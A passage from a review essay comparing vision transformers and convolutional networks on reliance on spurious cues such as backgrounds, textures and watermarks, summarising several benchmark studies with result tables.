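Lynch and colleagues agree with researchers who doubt that transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks. They include Mehta and colleagues in this group, which is odd because the best network in Mehta and colleagues' study was a ViT.

The ViT's score is somewhat uncertain because of how the model was tuned. For ERM, Lynch and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, and the ViT probably got the same search as the ResNets. They chose the combination with the highest accuracy on held-out images that had the training correlation. But all their training methods scored 98% to 99% on such images, so this accuracy hardly distinguishes robust settings from poor ones. They also searched on only two of the six versions and reused those settings for the other four. After the ViT's poor first results,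 they concentrated on ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, changing only the fine-tuning settings moved one DeiT-III's score by almost nine points, so better settings might have closed much of the gap here.

Spawrious also removes the counterexamples that Waterbirds keeps. In its one-to-one versions, the exceptions show a neutral background instead of a misleading one, and no breed appears in training on its test background. The many-to-many versions have no exceptions. Spawrious therefore can't test Ghosal and colleagues' explanation for ViT's lead, which is that ViT generalizes better from counterexamples. It measures which cue a network relies on when the training data gives it little reason to choose one over the other. By that measure, this ViT relied on the dog no more than the ResNets did.

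### Textures with an adjustable correlation

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, varied the share of counterexamples directly. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and made one texture for each class. They then blended a texture into every photograph at 35% strength. With probability p, the texture matches the photograph's class, and otherwise it belongs to a different class. For K classes, the texture carries this much information about the label, in bits:

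$$I = p\,\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\,\log_2\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1}$$

With ten classes, p = 0.10 gives zero bits, p = 0.75 gives 1.7 bits and p = 1 gives 3.3 bits, enough to determine the class.

In the conflict test, each image's object and texture belong to different classes. Conflict accuracy is the share of images for which the network predicts the object's class, and the texture-choice rate is the share for which it predicts the texture's class. Low conflict accuracy can come from relying on texture or from failing to recognize objects. The texture-choice rate helps distinguish these causes, because it is high when a network relies on texture, whereas a network that recognizes objects poorly spreads its errors over all classes.

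Park and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to frozen features from two ResNets, a ConvNeXt, a ViT, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP, here with a ViT), and to raw pixels. The averages over all seven were:

| Probability that the texture matches | Conflict accuracy | Texture-choice rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.75 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 1.00 | 11.4 | 85.5 |

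Raising the match probability from 0.10 to 0.75 lowered conflict accuracy by 12 points, and removing the remaining exceptions lowered it by another 34. In a similar test with handwritten digits, which also included Swin, accuracy fell even more steeply, from 58.9% to 0.5%. A benchmark without counterexamples is therefore much harder than one with a few, and there is no reason to expect networks to rank the same on both.

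The ViT did well when half the textures matched, with a conflict accuracy of 72.5% and a texture-choice rate of 8.9%. This is better than the table's average, but that average includes raw pixels, and the networks differ in pretraining and number of features. When the images were degraded and the texture always matched, the same ViT named the object in only 3.7% of conflict images and the texture in 85.1%. Park and colleagues advise against ranking architectures by these results, partly because raw pixels and untrained networks can score well on the simpler tasks.

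Their small networks trained from random weights give a fairer comparison, since both kinds learn from the same data. In one task, the networks had to name one of four shapes, each filled with one of four textures. When the texture was highly predictive of the shape, conflict accuracy was 5.6% for the CNN and 3.8% for the small ViT, so both relied on texture. The network with attention did far better than the CNN on textured digits. When the texture always matched the digit from the start of training, the network with attention named the digit in 48.0% of conflict images, compared with 3.2% for the CNN.

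The digit result is the study's clearest sign that attention can help, but the shape task shows that attention alone isn't enough. Convolution can also help inside a transformer. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) added convolution layers to a DeiT trained on images tinted a different color for each class, and its accuracy on untinted images rose from 53.5% to 62.4%.

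### Where in the network the cue enters

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compared a small DeiT with three CNNs, all pretrained on ImageNet. They made three training sets, each with a spurious feature: a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph as a watermark, the background in Waterbirds, and gender in CelebA. For each task, they also made a clean training set in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label.

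In the stronger of two settings, the cue matched the label in at least 127 of every 128 training images. The table gives the average error on clean test images after clean training and after training with the cue.

| Network | Watermark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4 → 17.5 | 2.0 → 19.9 | 5.8 → 20.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3 → 25.3 | 2.1 → 18.2 | 5.9 → 19.4 |
| VGG-11 | 7.2 → 52.4 | 2.5 → 25.3 | 6.0 → 21.3 |
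| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9 → 11.6 | 0.8 → 10.9 | 5.8 → 20.8 |

ConvNeXt-T had the lowest error on the first two tasks, and on CelebA the four networks were within two points of each other. DeiT-Ti beat ResNet-18 on the watermark but not on Waterbirds. In the weaker setting, where the cue matched in at least 15 of 16 images, the errors were very different, but the ranking on the watermark and on Waterbirds was the same. Size probably affected the ranking, since ConvNeXt-T has about five times as many parameters as DeiT-Ti.

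To find where the damage happens, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six consecutive blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean data and the others on biased data, in parallel, so that each block could adapt to its neighbors. Write err(c, s) for the error on clean test images when the early blocks learned from clean data and the later blocks from biased (skewed) data. Their two measures for the early blocks are then

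$$\text{encoding} = \text{err}(s,s) - \text{err}(c,s), \qquad \text{forgetting} = \text{err}(s,c) - \text{err}(c,c)$$

If clean early blocks make a biased network much more accurate, the biased early blocks must have encoded the spurious feature. If the error stays high after the later blocks learn from clean data, the early blocks have lost core features that the later blocks needed. Dividing either measure by the total increase in error, err(s, s) − err(c, c), gives the share that the early blocks account for.

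The transformer encoded the watermark earlier than the CNNs did. Its first three blocks accounted for 81% of the watermark's effect, compared with 39% in ResNet-18, 30% in ConvNeXt-T and 19% in VGG-11. On Waterbirds, the share was 51% for the transformer and 25% to 37% for the CNNs. All four networks encoded gender late, presumably because it is harder to recognize than a digit or a lake.

Part of this difference comes from how the networks are divided into blocks. DeiT-Ti's four middle blocks are equally deep, while ConvNeXt-T's fourth block contains half of the network's layers and accounts for most of its encoding of the watermark and the background. Early encoding doesn't necessarily make a network less robust, since DeiT-Ti lost less accuracy to the watermark than ResNet-18 did.

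Forgetting was much more similar across architectures. Training only the final linear layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, and DeiT-Ti's 69% to 85% was within the CNNs' range. This agrees with the last-layer retraining results, in which a biased network's features still describe the object well. Architecture explains 26% of the variation in where encoding happens but only 9% for forgetting, for which the optimizer matters most. I see no evidence here that attention protects core features from being lost.

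### Watermarks and textures in ImageNet

Researchers added the cues described so far, but Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found one that was already in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, and networks learn to associate such characters with cartons. To measure this, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet validation set with a similar watermark on every picture.

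They also tested reliance on texture with Stylized-ImageNet and on backgrounds with ImageNet-9. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each change removed for two CNNs and three ViTs, all trained with labels on ImageNet-1k.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| RegNet-32GF | 80.9 | 14.1 | 69.3 | 6.4 |
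| ViT-B/32 | 75.9 | 8.7 | 57.2 | 6.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 6.7 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6 | 6.1 | 61.4 | 6.5 |

All three ViTs lost much less accuracy to the watermark and less to the change of texture. They had no advantage on backgrounds, where ResNet-50 lost the least by a small margin. The ranking therefore depends on the cue, even with the same networks and pretraining images.

The watermark column probably overstates the difference in reliance on a spurious feature. With its original last layer, ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. Most of the lost answers must therefore have gone to other classes, perhaps because the characters cover part of the object. A more direct measure is how much the watermark helps networks recognize real cartons. Adding it raised accuracy on that class by 40 points for ResNet-50,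 32 for RegNet and 26 to 34 for the ViTs, so the two families overlap. These gains amount to only 13 to 20 photographs, because ImageNet's validation set has just 50 cartons.

Training methods changed the watermark results about as much as architecture did. ResNet-50 trained with CutMix lost 14.8 points instead of 26.7, which closes about two-thirds of the gap to ViT-B/32. A ViT-B/16 pretrained without labels, using MoCo v3, lost 16.0 points, more than twice as much as the one trained with labels. A RegNet pretrained on a billion Instagram images lost only 6.5, about the same as the ViT-B/16 trained with labels. The ViTs' lead on texture may not depend on attention either. They kept about 18% accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, and the CNN that Wang, Bai and colleagues built with 16×16 patches had reached 17.0%.

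CutMix shows that a training recipe can help with one cue without making a model robust in general. Li and colleagues also made UrbanCars, a test with two cues, in which city cars and country cars usually appear with a matching background and a matching object beside them. CutMix tripled the accuracy that a ResNet-50 lost when only the background was unusual, from 15.3 to 45.0 points, much as BiT's accuracy collapsed with CutMix on Waterbirds. UrbanCars can't show whether transformers or convolutional networks are better, because Li and colleagues tested only ResNet-50 on it, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) did the same in a later comparison of training methods.

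### Animals in unusual places

Pasted backgrounds and generated dogs may look artificial to a network. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used real photographs instead. Their test, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 pictures of 45 kinds of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife observations. For each animal, one group of pictures has a common background and the other a less common one, such as snow and grass for polar bears.

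The table gives accuracy for networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The last column is the error rate on unusual backgrounds divided by the error rate on usual ones.

| Network | Usual background | Unusual background | Drop | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 | 1.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 1.66 |
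| ViT-L/16 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 11.1 | 1.68 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 80.5 | 8.1 | 1.71 |

ConvNeXt-B has the smallest drop, as ConvNeXts did in the background test by Pinto and colleagues. The other two ConvNeXt sizes have similar drops, and all three have smaller drops than every ViT. Patch size also matters, since ViT-B/32 does no better than ResNet-50 while ViT-B/16 loses 5.5 points less.

An unusual background multiplies the error rate by a similar factor, about 1.7 or 1.8, in every network in the table. ConvNeXt-B's smaller drop and ViT-B/16's advantage over the ResNets therefore seem to come mostly from making fewer mistakes whatever the background. ViT-B/16 is only very slightly ahead of ConvNeXt-B by this measure.

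OpenAI's CLIP networks share the same pretraining images and objective, so their architectures can be compared. ViT-B/16 dropped by 16.5 points, ResNet-101 by 19.1 and a larger ResNet by 21.0. These drops favor the transformer, but ResNet-101 had the lowest ratio of errors (1.54, compared with 1.61 for ViT-B/16). Again, changing the data had a larger effect than changing the architecture. A CLIP ViT-B/16 dropped by 20.0 points when pretrained on LAION-2B and by 14.4 when pretrained on the filtered DFN-2B.

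Two features of CounterAnimal limit its use for comparing architectures. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds based on where a CLIP ViT-B/32 lost accuracy, which may make the test somewhat harder for ViTs than for CNNs. The two groups also contain different photographs. A vulture in a tree may be harder to recognize than one in the sky because branches hide it, regardless of what the network has learned about backgrounds.

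### The tests side by side

In this table, "same images" means the networks were pretrained on the same images but not with the same recipe. A lead means higher accuracy or a smaller drop in accuracy, without correcting for size.

| Test | Cue | Transformers | CNNs | Pretraining matched? | Which family led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious | Background | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | No, larger dataset for ViT | CNNs |
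| Shapes with textures | Texture | Small ViT | Small CNN | Yes, no pretraining | Neither |
| Digits with textures | Texture | Small attention network | Small CNN | Yes, no pretraining | Transformer |
| CIFAR-10 with watermarks | Digit in the corner | DeiT-Ti | VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T | Same images | CNNs, through ConvNeXt |
| Waterbirds, stronger correlation | Background | DeiT-Ti | VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T | Same images | CNNs, through ConvNeXt |
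| CelebA, stronger correlation | Gender | DeiT-Ti | VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T | Same images | Neither |
| ImageNet-W | Watermark | Three ViTs | ResNet-50, RegNet | Same images | Transformers |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Texture | Three ViTs | ResNet-50, RegNet | Same images | Transformers |
| ImageNet-9 | Background | Three ViTs | ResNet-50, RegNet | Same images | Neither |
| CounterAnimal, ImageNet networks | Background | Four ViTs | ResNets, three ConvNeXts | Same images | CNNs, through ConvNeXt |
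| CounterAnimal, OpenAI's CLIP | Background | ViT-B/16 | Two ResNets | Same images and objective | Transformer |
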